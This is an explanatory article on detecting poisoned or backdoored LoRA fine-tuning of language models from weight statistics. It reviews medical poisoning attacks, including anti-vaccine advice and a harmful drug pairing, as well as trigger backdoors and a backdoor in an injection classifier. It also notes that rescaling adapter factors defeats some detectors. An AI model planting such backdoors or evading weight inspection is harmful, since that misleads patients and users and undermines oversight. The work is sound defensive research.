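# Detecting poisoned fine-tuning from shifts in a language model's weights

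## What does fine-tuning change in a model, and how is the change measured?

Detecting poisoned fine-tuning from weights means using only the numbers inside a language model to decide whether someone tampered with the examples in its last round of training. A language model predicts text one piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged mostly in large matrices. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, in which a company, hospital or hobbyist trains the model further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers medical questions, for example, or writes in a house style.

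For each example, the training program computes how likely the model was to produce the desired answer, works out which small change to each weight would make that answer more likely, and applies the changes. It repeats this thousands of times, using the same arithmetic for harmless and malicious examples. Whoever trains the model usually releases it without the training set, so the only trace of that data in the release is the change in the weights.

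### The weight update

The natural way to look at that movement is to subtract. If W_base is one of the model's matrices before fine-tuning and W_tuned is the same matrix afterwards, the weight update is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base.

The weight change, ΔW, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, so an entry that went from 0.120 to 0.123 becomes 0.003. Clean and poisoned models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same weights, and the subtraction removes this shared part. It only works with the right base, because if someone subtracts an earlier release by mistake, ΔW also includes the changes from all the training between the releases.

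When every weight is free to move, ΔW is as large as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took GPT-3 as their example: it has 175 billion weights, so each fine-tuned version means another 175 billion numbers to store. Their remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the base weights and trains a compressed ΔW. For a base matrix with d rows and k columns, the update is a product of two thin matrices,

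ΔW = BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product has the full d × k shape, so it can be added to W_base. The person who trains the adapter sets r, the rank, and sets it low. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, a side of the matrix is typically 4,096 long and the rank is 8. B and A together then hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix has about 16.8 million, or 256 times as many.

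The rank-r update BA is a sum of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds a fixed pattern to the output, scaled by how strongly the input matches. A rank-8 update can therefore make at most eight independent changes of this kind, while an update of unrestricted rank could make thousands.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW starts at exactly zero and comes entirely from the fine-tuning. The software also multiplies BA by a constant α/r, where α is another setting the trainer chooses. Anyone who computes the size of an update from the files has to include this constant. Multiplying every entry of B by ten and dividing every entry of A by ten leaves BA unchanged, so a statistic computed on A and B separately can change while the model behaves exactly as before.

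People share fine-tuned models as adapters because they take less storage. Hu and colleagues cut a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting two matrices per layer at rank 4. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, had over 10,000 adapters by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. A publisher can instead add BA to the base weights and release the merged result. An inspector then needs the base model to recover the update, whereas a separate adapter file contains it directly.

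### Which matrices move

A transformer, the design behind current language models, is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block combines information from different positions in the text, using four matrices called query, key, value and output. The MLP block processes each position separately, and in most recent open models it uses three matrices called gate, up and down. Researchers call all seven matrices projections.

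Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP frozen, partly for simplicity. Adapting the query and value matrices became customary, and these are the default layers in PEFT's *Method comparison*, a note in the code history of Hugging Face's fine-tuning library. Sebastian Raschka, in *Where to insert LoRA adapters*, traces this choice to an early experiment that never tried the MLP matrices. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret*, compared placements on Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open models. Attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, although the two had nearly the same number of trainable weights (0.25 and 0.24 billion), and adapting attention as well as the MLP did not improve results further. Practice has since changed, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to another of its training libraries,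 now includes a setting that applies LoRA to all the weight matrices.

Adapters in circulation do not all modify the same matrices. One may modify two matrices per layer and another all seven. A detector that examines only attention matrices misses the second adapter's changes to the MLP matrices. Based on the Thinking Machines results, most of the learning may happen there.

### Two kinds of poisoning

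Poisoned data are training examples that someone has altered or added to make the model misbehave. The misbehaviour can take two forms, which differ in when they appear.

In untriggered poisoning, the model misbehaves on ordinary inputs that contain no code word. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on real patient notes paired with answers that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination. On ordinary notes, a poisoned Llama 2 7B recommended the vaccine in 1.5% of cases, compared with 95% for the same model fine-tuned on clean answers. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the inputs alone and change only the answers. The harm from untriggered poisoning can still be limited to one topic.

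A backdoor stays hidden until the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears and otherwise works normally. In symbols, the model computes f_clean(x) if the input x lacks the trigger and f_toxic(x) if x contains it. The trigger can also be a style of writing rather than a searchable string. One of the backdoors that Sun and colleagues trained responds to text in a biblical style.

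Asking about vaccines will quickly expose the poisoned medical model, but a tester who does not know a backdoored model's trigger can question it for a long time and see nothing wrong. This is the main reason to examine the weights.

Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the test inputs carry the trigger, and the rate for an unpoisoned model should be close to zero. Success is harder to measure for attacks without a trigger, because an untouched model may already do what the attacker wants. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B recommended the vaccine in 26% of the cases that Yang and colleagues tested, so counting every case without a recommendation as a success would give a rate of 74% with no attack. Yang and colleagues therefore count a success only where the untouched model gave a positive answer and the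 attack changed it, so their rates and those in backdoor papers measure somewhat different things.

The poison rate, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, varies even more. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, and Yang and colleagues used rates up to 100%.

### Two attackers and one inspector

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by what they control. Two of its categories matter for fine-tuning.

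An attacker with control of training data can slip examples into a set that somebody else will train on. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, for example, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Instruction data gathered from large numbers of contributors offer another way in. The victim then trains with the victim's own procedure. This attacker does not choose the rank, the learning rate or the moment to stop, and cannot touch the weights afterwards. (Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on such attacks nevertheless assume an attacker who knows the victim's procedure, which lets the attacker rehearse.)

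An attacker with control of the model does the training and publishes the result. In the scenario that Sun and colleagues describe, the publisher poisons the data, checks that the attack works and that the adapter still does well at its ordinary task, and uploads it. The publisher controls every step up to the upload, but not what a defender does with the file afterwards. Fendley and colleagues include in this category attackers who change the training objective. Such an attacker could add a term that penalises whatever pattern a known detector uses. An attacker who controls only the data affects the shape of the weight update indirectly, and that shape also depends on training settings that someone else chooses.

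The victims also differ in what they can inspect. A company whose training set was poisoned by an outsider can search that set, but someone who downloads an adapter has only its weights.

Most of the research puts the inspector in the downloader's position. Sun and colleagues give their defender only the adapter weights, without the training data, the training settings, the trigger or any knowledge of the task. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also rule out running the model, because a repository may need to screen thousands of adapters before it lets any of them run. The base model is often public, so the inspector can usually get it. The inspector may also have a clean reference, meaning one or more models believed to be unpoisoned. Some kinds of clean reference allow much stronger comparisons than others.

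### Measuring size and shape

A single ΔW can have millions of entries, so detectors reduce it to a few statistics. Most published detectors use one or more of the six below.

The simplest is the largest absolute entry, written L∞:

L∞ = max |wᵢⱼ|,

where wᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j. Yang and colleagues used it, and applied it to the factors A and B instead of their product. The two factors do not start alike. B begins at zero, so fine-tuning produced every entry in it, whereas the largest entry of A partly reflects the random numbers that A started with.

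L∞ depends on one extreme weight. The Frobenius norm takes in all of them:

‖ΔW‖_F = √(sum of all wᵢⱼ²).

It measures the total size of the update and carries no information about how the change is organised. For that one needs the singular values. Any matrix splits into a sum of independent pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Here each vᵢ is a unit vector in the layer's input space, and each uᵢ is a unit vector in its output space. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ ≥ 0 are the strengths of the pieces. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, multiplied by σ₁. A LoRA update of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values. The Frobenius norm equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

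Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute the singular values of ΔW with little computation, without decomposing the large matrix itself. They factor B into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns times a small r × r matrix, and do the same with the transpose of A. They then multiply the first small matrix by the transpose of the second. The product is an r × r matrix with the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. At rank 16, they therefore decompose a 16 × 16 matrix instead of one with thousands of rows.

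Concentration is the largest singular value as a share of the total:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

It equals 1 when a single direction does all the work and 1/r when all the directions are equally strong. Spectral entropy uses the whole list. Write pᵢ for σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values; then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ).

It is 0 when one direction has everything and reaches its maximum, ln r, when the singular values are all equal.

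Kurtosis goes back to the individual entries. With w̄ for their average,

K = average of (w − w̄)⁴ / [average of (w − w̄)²]².

Rare large entries count heavily in kurtosis because it uses a fourth power. Entries that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts 3 and reports 0. If ninety-nine entries are 0 and one is 1, the kurtosis is about 98 before any subtraction. Two updates with identical singular values can differ in kurtosis, because the singular values do not determine how the change is distributed over individual weights.

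Two updates of rank 4 show why it helps to have more than one of these measures. The flat update has singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2, while the peaked update has 3.46, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15.

| Statistic | Flat update | Peaked update |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of singular values | 8 | 6.93 |
| Concentration | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.39 | 1.24 |

The squares add up to 16 for both updates, so both have a Frobenius norm of 4, and the norm does not distinguish them. Concentration is twice as high in the peaked update, and entropy is lower, though by a smaller factor. The peaked update's shares are one half and three of one sixth each, so its entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6 = 1.24.

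The largest singular value also separates these two updates, at 2 for the flat one and 3.46 for the peaked one, but it depends on size as well as shape. Doubling the flat update raises its largest singular value to 4, above that of the peaked one, although it is as flat as before. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis do not change under such rescaling. L∞ and the Frobenius norm do, so a higher learning rate or a longer training run may raise them even without poisoning.

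One weakness of the shape statistics is that they depend on the adapter's rank. A perfectly flat update has a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39 at rank 4, but a concentration of 0.125 and an entropy of 2.08 at rank 8. An inspector who compares adapters of different rank without correcting for this will see differences in shape that come from the rank setting in the training script.

### Scoring a detector

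A detector turns the statistics into one score per model, higher for more suspicious. Two numbers describe how well the scores work.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean adapters score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two poisoned ones score 0.5 and 0.8. The poisoned adapter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every poisoned model above every clean one give 1.0.

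To use the scores, the inspector has to choose a threshold and flag every model above it. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector catches both poisoned adapters in the example but also flags one clean adapter in three. At 0.7, the false-positive rate drops to zero, but the detector misses one poisoned adapter. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases, so a repository cannot tell from it alone how many clean adapters it would reject.

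## What did the study of poisoned medical models find in the weights?

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used L∞, the simplest of these statistics, to compare adapters trained on clean and on poisoned medical answers. They posted a preprint in June 2024 that analyzed weights from Llama 2 70B. For the peer-reviewed version, published in October 2025, they repeated the analysis on the newer Llama-3.3 70B and softened their conclusion.

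### Two answers to every patient note

The patient notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from over 40,000 critical-care patients at one US hospital. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes, which cut their average length from 4,042 to 696 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). They trained on 1,000 of the notes and tested on the other 200. They also tested on 200 case summaries from PMC-Patients, a collection drawn from published medical articles, and the poisoned models behaved much the same.

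Each of the three tasks had a normal question and a malicious instruction added to it. For vaccination, the question was whether the patient should get a COVID-19 vaccine, and the added instruction was to explain why the patient's condition might cause complications and conclude against the vaccine. For prescribing, the instruction was to always list ibuprofen and warfarin, a harmful combination. For diagnostic tests, it was to add an ultrasound, an X-ray, an MRI, a CT and an OCT scan.

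Every note therefore had a clean answer and a malicious answer to each question. The fine-tuning data paired the normal question, without the malicious addition, with one answer or the other, so a poisoned model learned to give the bad advice unprompted. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a cloud service, along with several open models: Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama-3.3 70B, the chat model Vicuna and the medical model PMC-LLaMA. They could examine the weights of only the open models.

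The attack worked on all the models. Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine in 86.57% of cases after clean fine-tuning and in 2.49% after poisoned fine-tuning. The rates for Llama-3.3 70B, the model in the published weight analysis, were as follows:

| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
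| Harmful drug combination | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 40.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 79.5% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 74.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI | 36.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Poisoning barely affected GPT-4o's scores on general medical exams. Yang and colleagues gave the model three standard sets of medical questions after clean and after poisoned fine-tuning, and they describe the scores as being at the same level. That is mostly right, and the model poisoned to over-order tests even scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on one set (81.5% against 80.2%). But the vaccine-poisoned model lost 3.7 points on another set and the drug-poisoned model lost 6.5 points on the third, and both losses are at least three times their standard error. Someone without a clean model for comparison couldn't notice either loss, since 70% is an unremarkable score.

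Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, but its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would give 50% on an even mix, so the figure is probably the share of malicious answers it caught. They then looked in the weights for another sign of the attack.

### Larger entries, mostly in B

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3 70B with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned samples, using rank-64 adapters on all the attention and MLP linear layers. The model has hundreds of these layers, each with its own A and B matrices, and they plotted the distribution of L∞ over these matrices. The values were larger at 50% than at 0%, and largest at 100%. The difference was clearer in B than in A.

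This contrast is plausible because A starts with random numbers, which partly hide whatever training adds, while B starts at zero. Only B can change in the first training step, because changing A has no effect while B is zero.

One referee complained in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* that the three histograms were hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues added smoothed curves, but the referee replied that the values were still too similar for anyone to act on. The draft had also said to expect larger weights because changing a model's output takes more adjustment. The referee called this claim "completely unsubstantiated", since the size of the weights depends on the data and on how training unfolds, and recommended removing the whole analysis.

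Yang and colleagues conceded that A differs little, but kept the analysis because of B. They changed "generally larger weights" in the draft to "somewhat larger" in the published article, with references to earlier work on backdoors.

The referee had a point about usefulness, because Yang and colleagues only plot the shift and describe it in words. They set no threshold, train no classifier and report no error rate, while the later detectors have all three. The plot doesn't show how many clean adapters an inspector would wrongly flag.

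### Shrinking the weights

If the large entries carry the attack, shrinking them should weaken it. Yang and colleagues tried this by replacing each weight x in the poisoned adapter with

x(1 − αe^(−x)),

where α sets the strength. They describe the formula as scaling larger values more than smaller ones. With α = 0.004 for A and 0.008 for B, the poisoned weights came to resemble the normal ones, and they also tried half and double these settings.

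The printed formula does not fit that description. With α = 0.004, a weight of 0.01 is multiplied by 1 − 0.00396, since e^(−0.01) is about 0.990, and so loses 0.396%. A weight of 0.1 loses 0.362% and a weight of 1 loses 0.147%, so larger positive weights lose a smaller share. Negative weights of larger magnitude do lose a larger share, but the effect is tiny at this scale, where a weight of −0.01 loses 0.404%. Larger weights lose more in absolute terms, but they would also do so if every weight were multiplied by 0.996, which is almost exactly what the formula does to small weights.

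If Yang and colleagues ran the formula as printed, they shrank the entries of A by about 0.4% and those of B by about 0.8%, and this was enough to make the poisoned distributions look normal. The gap between the clean and poisoned weights must then have been very small to begin with, which would explain why the referee had trouble seeing it. Alternatively, their code changed the weights more than the printed formula would.

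At the strongest setting, the product BA shrinks by only about 2.4%, so it is odd that the attack success rate for X-rays fell from 100% to 72%. In the preprint, with Llama 2 70B, it had fallen from 52.4% to 24.8%. Other tasks improved less.

The small number of cases may be part of the answer. An attack that adds X-rays can only succeed on notes where the model would otherwise have left the X-ray out. The cleanly fine-tuned Llama-3.3 left it out in 12.4% of cases, or about 25 notes, and 72% is 18 out of 25. If Yang and colleagues used those notes as the denominator, their best published result depends on seven patients. The preprint's figures fit the same method. The cleanly fine-tuned Llama 2 70B left out the X-ray on about 105 notes, and 55 and 26 out of 105 are 52.4% and 24.8%.

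Even a solid drop would be little evidence that the large entries in particular matter, because shrinking any adapter moves the model back towards its base, whichever weights did the harm. To show that the large entries matter, Yang and colleagues would have to compare this with shrinking the small ones and check that a clean adapter still works after the same rescaling. They report neither test. They call the results inconsistent and, in their replies to the referees, accept that rescaling is not yet a reliable defence.

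### Other reasons for larger entries

The trend in the weights could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs with other seeds, and the instructions for their code describe one model for each poisoning level, with no option for setting a seed. The hundreds of matrices in each adapter can't substitute for repeated runs, because they all come from the same run, with the same examples in the same order. The article's confidence intervals come from resampling the test results, so they show how the recommendation rates might vary with other patients, not how the weights might vary with another seed. The trend appeared in both Llama 2 70B and Llama-3.3 70B, which is some evidence against chance, but two models are not many. Only repeated clean runs can show how much the seed alone changes the weights.

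The form of the answers may also have enlarged the entries of B. The malicious vaccine prompt was a request for an explanation and a fixed conclusion, while the normal prompt was only a question about whether to recommend the vaccine. The malicious drug and test prompts put the same names into every answer. The poisoned answers were therefore more repetitive than the clean ones, and probably differed in length. Yang and colleagues do not report comparing the two sets for length or style. A harmless dataset with a stock phrase in every answer might enlarge the entries of B just as much.

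A third possible explanation is that larger weights may reflect a larger change in behaviour, whether or not the change is harmful. Llama-3.3 70B already recommended the vaccine almost always and the harmful drug combination almost never, so clean training had little to change on these tasks, while poisoned training had to reverse both tendencies. Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine in only 8% of cases before any fine-tuning, so the clean data changed its behaviour on this task far more than the poisoned data did. On the drug combination and the scans, though, the poisoned data changed its behaviour more. A harmless dataset that reverses some tendency of the model as thoroughly as the poison does would be a useful control, but the study doesn't include one.

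The poisoning levels were also very high. Yang and colleagues plot L∞ for 50% and 100% poisoned data, whereas backdoor experiments often use 1% to 5%. Their attack needed a lot of poisoned data, and for CT scans and X-rays its effect kept growing until about 75% of the samples were malicious. If the shift in L∞ is barely visible at these levels, there is little reason to expect it to be visible at 1%.

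### The same adapter with different numbers

Measuring A and B separately has a more basic problem, which is that multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves BA unchanged. If the largest entry of A is 0.02 and the largest entry of B is 0.005, multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 changes these to 0.2 and 0.0005. The adapter now looks ten times more suspicious judged by A and ten times less suspicious judged by B, although the model gives the same answers as before.

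*Learning on LoRAs* (2024) gives the general rule. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA,

because R and its inverse cancel in the middle. Multiplying by 10 is only the simplest choice of R. Others can make the largest entries of both matrices smaller at once. Take an adapter of rank 4 in which one row of B is (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and one column of A has the same four numbers. Together they produce an entry of 0.01 in BA. An R that mixes the four directions evenly turns both into (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), and the entry in BA is 4 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is again 0.01. Both peaks have halved and the model has not changed at all.

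Whoever publishes an adapter can do this after training, with almost no effort. Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that rewords the user's question before the model sees it. Rewording lowered the success of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by about 43% on average, but only by about 10% once the attacker had trained on reworded questions. They did not test whether an attacker could prepare in a similar way against detection from the weights.

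Measuring the product BA solves this particular problem. *W2T* (2026) includes a proof that the singular value decomposition of BA is the same for every equivalent pair of A and B. The Frobenius norm of BA is also the same for every such pair, and so is L∞ when computed on BA instead of on the two factors.

Yang and colleagues' comparison can still be informative, because they trained all the adapters themselves and nobody rescaled them afterwards. Every run used the same rule for starting values, the same rank, learning rate and batch size, and four passes over the data. The way an update is divided between A and B is therefore not arbitrary. If B has larger entries in the poisoned run, either the examples or the seed made them larger.

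An inspector who has downloaded a stranger's adapter cannot assume any of this. The publisher may have used a higher learning rate or rescaled the factors. The amount of training data also matters. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, a 2024 paper on adapters for image generators, found that updates get smaller as the fine-tuning set grows, so large weights might only mean that the publisher had few examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that without a baseline it is hard to tell whether a single model's weights are unusually high or low.

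## Why would poisoned data leave a recognisable mark?

Yang and colleagues' results do not explain why poisoning would enlarge the weights. A simplified model of one training step shows when poisoned data would leave a mark and what could hide it.

### A sketch of one training step

What follows is only a sketch, and real fine-tuning departs from it in several ways. Take one layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. For each example, the training program computes an error vector e, the direction in which the layer's output should move to make the desired answer more likely. The most direct way to move it is to add a multiple of exᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of e times the j-th entry of x. One step on n clean and k poisoned examples therefore gives

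ΔW = η/(n + k) × (sum of eᵢxᵢᵀ over all the examples),

where η is the learning rate.

Now suppose the k poisoned examples all contain the same trigger and all demand the same response. Each poisoned input is then t + cᵢ, where t comes from the trigger and cᵢ from the rest of the text, and the poisoned examples share an error u. The cᵢ differ from one example to the next and partly cancel, but the k copies of utᵀ add up. The update therefore contains the term

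ηk/(n + k) × utᵀ.

This term has rank one, with the trigger as its input direction and the attacker's response as its output direction. Its only nonzero singular value is ηk/(n + k) · |u||t|, which is also its Frobenius norm.

In this model the strength of the mark is proportional to the poisoned share, so 5% poisoning leaves a mark five times as strong as 1%. Whether an inspector can see it depends on the rest of the update. If the mark is perpendicular to the rest, their squared norms add, so a mark one fifth as large as the rest raises the total norm by only 2%, and one a tenth as large raises it by 0.5%. Two clean runs with different seeds could easily differ by more than that.

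Poisoning without a trigger adds no separate term of this kind. In the medical attack, the clean and poisoned sets differed only in their answers, so both produce terms of the form "error times what the questions have in common", but with different errors. Such poisoning may change the direction of the update without making the update larger or more concentrated.

Training a model to give a harmless stock answer also adds a rank-one term to the weight update, as a backdoor does. For example, a shop might train a model to answer every message containing "refund" with the same sentence.

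### Where real training departs from the sketch

LoRA trains a low-rank update BA instead of training W directly. The first step changes only B, by a multiple of e(Ax)ᵀ, so BA changes by a multiple of exᵀAᵀA, where the sketch has exᵀ. The trigger direction t becomes AᵀAt, which depends only on the part of t in the span of A's few rows. The mark still has rank one after this step, but it shares a small number of directions with everything else the adapter learns.

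Most fine-tuning also uses the optimiser Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Halving every gradient then barely changes the step, so the size of the mark need not follow k/(n + k). Training also takes many steps, and once the model reliably gives the attacker's response, the error u shrinks towards zero and the mark stops growing, however many poisoned examples remain.

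The trigger component t is not fixed in advance, because deeper layers receive a mixture of the trigger and the surrounding text. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained backdoors with the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, responded to almost any RFC citation after training. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same poisoned data, mostly responded to prompts that began with "per", including one that began with "perfunctory". The same poisoned data can therefore leave marks in different directions in different models.

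Formal theory also needs simplifying assumptions. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* analyses LoRA under poisoning with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights.

### Concentration or size?

The sketch is consistent with two accounts of how a backdoor changes the weights. It might concentrate the update in a few directions because it is a simple rule, or it might enlarge the update slightly in many matrices at once because it gives the model more to learn. Two studies from 2026 tested single statistics, and each supported a different account.

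Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues favour concentration as the mark of poisoning. For three small open models, they measured how well each statistic alone separated 400 clean adapters from 100 poisoned ones, although their full detector combines the statistics. They averaged the AUROC over the four attention projections. Lelle, who favours size, trained adapters to label prompts as INJECTION (attempts to override an AI system's instructions) or BENIGN. The poisoned training sets contained the 546 clean examples plus 15 to 24 injection prompts that began with the trigger and were labelled BENIGN. Lelle compared 30 adapters trained on these sets with four clean ones.

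| Statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, range over three models | Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.57–0.61 | 0.98 for the mean over all matrices, 1.00 for the spread between matrices |
| Largest singular value | 0.62–0.65 | – |
| Concentration | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 for several related measures |
| Spectral entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 for all matrices, 0.92 for the MLP |
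| Kurtosis | 0.79–0.98 | – |

Entropy falls when a few directions dominate. In the MLP matrices, the poisoned adapter had lower entropy in about 92% of the clean–poisoned pairs. This is some sign of concentration, which does not fit Lelle's conclusion that the data "decisively rejected" the concentration account. The norm separates these adapters better than entropy does.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe poisoned adapters as more concentrated, but their single-statistic scores cannot show this. They report either the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, because the direction of the difference can flip between models. From a score of 0.83, a reader can tell that concentration differs between clean and poisoned adapters, but not which group is more concentrated.

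The high kurtosis score is consistent with the concentration account. If the entries of u and t each follow a bell curve, the entries of utᵀ have a kurtosis of 3 × 3 = 9. A sum of sixteen such matrices of equal strength has a kurtosis of only about 3.4, because its entries are closer to a bell curve. Kurtosis therefore rises as one direction comes to dominate the sum. In the Llama model, however, kurtosis scored 0.98 and concentration only 0.80, so kurtosis must also reflect something else, perhaps a few rows or columns with unusually large entries.

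### What could explain the conflict

Both studies used rank-16 adapters, so rank is not the explanation. Most other parts of the designs differ.

The choice of clean adapters probably explains why the norm worked so poorly in one study and so well in the other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained theirs on eight datasets, including general instructions, school mathematics, programming and film reviews. Different tasks need updates of different sizes, and a 2% shift would be hard to detect among those differences. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters shared one task, one set of clean examples and one training procedure, so even small shifts in size were detectable. The average increase in the norm ranged from 0.40% to 2.91% across the seven projections.

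Mixed tasks can also mislead in the other direction. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list their poisoned adapters by trigger and poisoning rate but not by ordinary task. If the poisoned adapters covered fewer tasks than the clean ones, part of the difference in shape could come from the tasks rather than the poisoning.

Lelle adapted 196 matrices, covering all seven projections in all 28 layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues appear to have adapted only four, the attention projections in layer 21, since they call the other layers "non-finetuned". A backdoor confined to four matrices has to change at least one of them strongly. With 196, training can produce the same behaviour through many faint changes, which would raise the norms slightly and leave the shape of each matrix almost unchanged.

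Lelle's best statistic measures how much the norms vary across the 196 matrices, so it also has no real counterpart in the single-layer design. The gate matrices already had the largest norms in the clean adapters, and their norms grew most under poisoning, which widened the spread. The other study did not cover the MLP matrices.

The attacker's chosen output may matter as well. An adapter that prints "HACKED" has to learn a response that its clean counterpart never gives. Lelle's attacker wanted the word BENIGN, which the clean classifier also learns to produce. Training on a two-word task may concentrate the clean update from the start, and a backdoor then has a different effect on its shape. Suppose that poisoning adds 1 to one singular value:

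| | Singular values | Concentration | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, clean | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Flat, poisoned | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 4.58 |
| Peaked, clean | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Peaked, poisoned | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 4.69 |

The norm rises in both cases, but concentration rises in one and falls in the other. Nobody has checked whether this happened in either study. To settle this, someone would have to compute both sets of statistics on the same adapters, varying whether the tasks are matched or mixed and whether few or many matrices are trained.

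Lelle's figures also rest on only four clean adapters. Pairing each with the 30 poisoned adapters gives 120 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means the poisoned adapter had the higher value in 118 of them. One more clean adapter with an unusually large norm would lower the score considerably. In the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, differences between seeds hid the shift in size, which is consistent with the sketch.

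### Reading the strongest direction

Statistics on the size and shape of a weight update don't show what the update does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined this for one matrix, the output projection of attention in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B. This matrix adds to the running vector that the model eventually converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They took the strongest output direction of the update, applied the same conversion to it and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then recorded the rank of the first token belonging to "HACKED", the attacker's word, or 21 if the list had no such token.

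| Adapters | Mean position |
|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 |
| 1% poisoned | 20.35 |
| 3% poisoned | 9.59 |
| 5% poisoned | 4.75 |

This matches the sketch, which predicts that the direction u points towards the attacker's response and becomes easier to read as the poisoned share grows. When the poisoned share was 1%, u was usually unreadable. The largest singular value was a weak statistic in the same study, so the strongest direction can point towards the attacker's word without being unusually strong.

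The experimenters knew which word to look for, though, and "HACKED" is easy to notice. An attacker's response made of everyday words would be harder to tell from ordinary training. In Lelle's classifier, for example, BENIGN at the top of the list would not be evidence of poisoning.

### The matrix that moved most

The gate matrices grew by 2.91% on average, the up matrices by 2.61% and the down matrices by 1.87%. Lelle first took the gate's growth as a sign that the backdoor worked through it, then tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes.

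Lelle ran a clean adapter on 30 injection prompts with the trigger and saved the outputs of one projection in four neighbouring layers. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replacing its outputs at those points with the saved ones. If the poisoned adapter's own outputs there carry the backdoor, the attack should fail. Lelle repeated this for all 25 groups of four neighbouring layers.

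| Replaced outputs | Growth in norm | Lowest attack success (0.733 without patching) | Layers | Groups below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1.87% | 0.033 | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |
| Gate | 2.91% | 0.100 | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Value (attention) | 0.40% | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |

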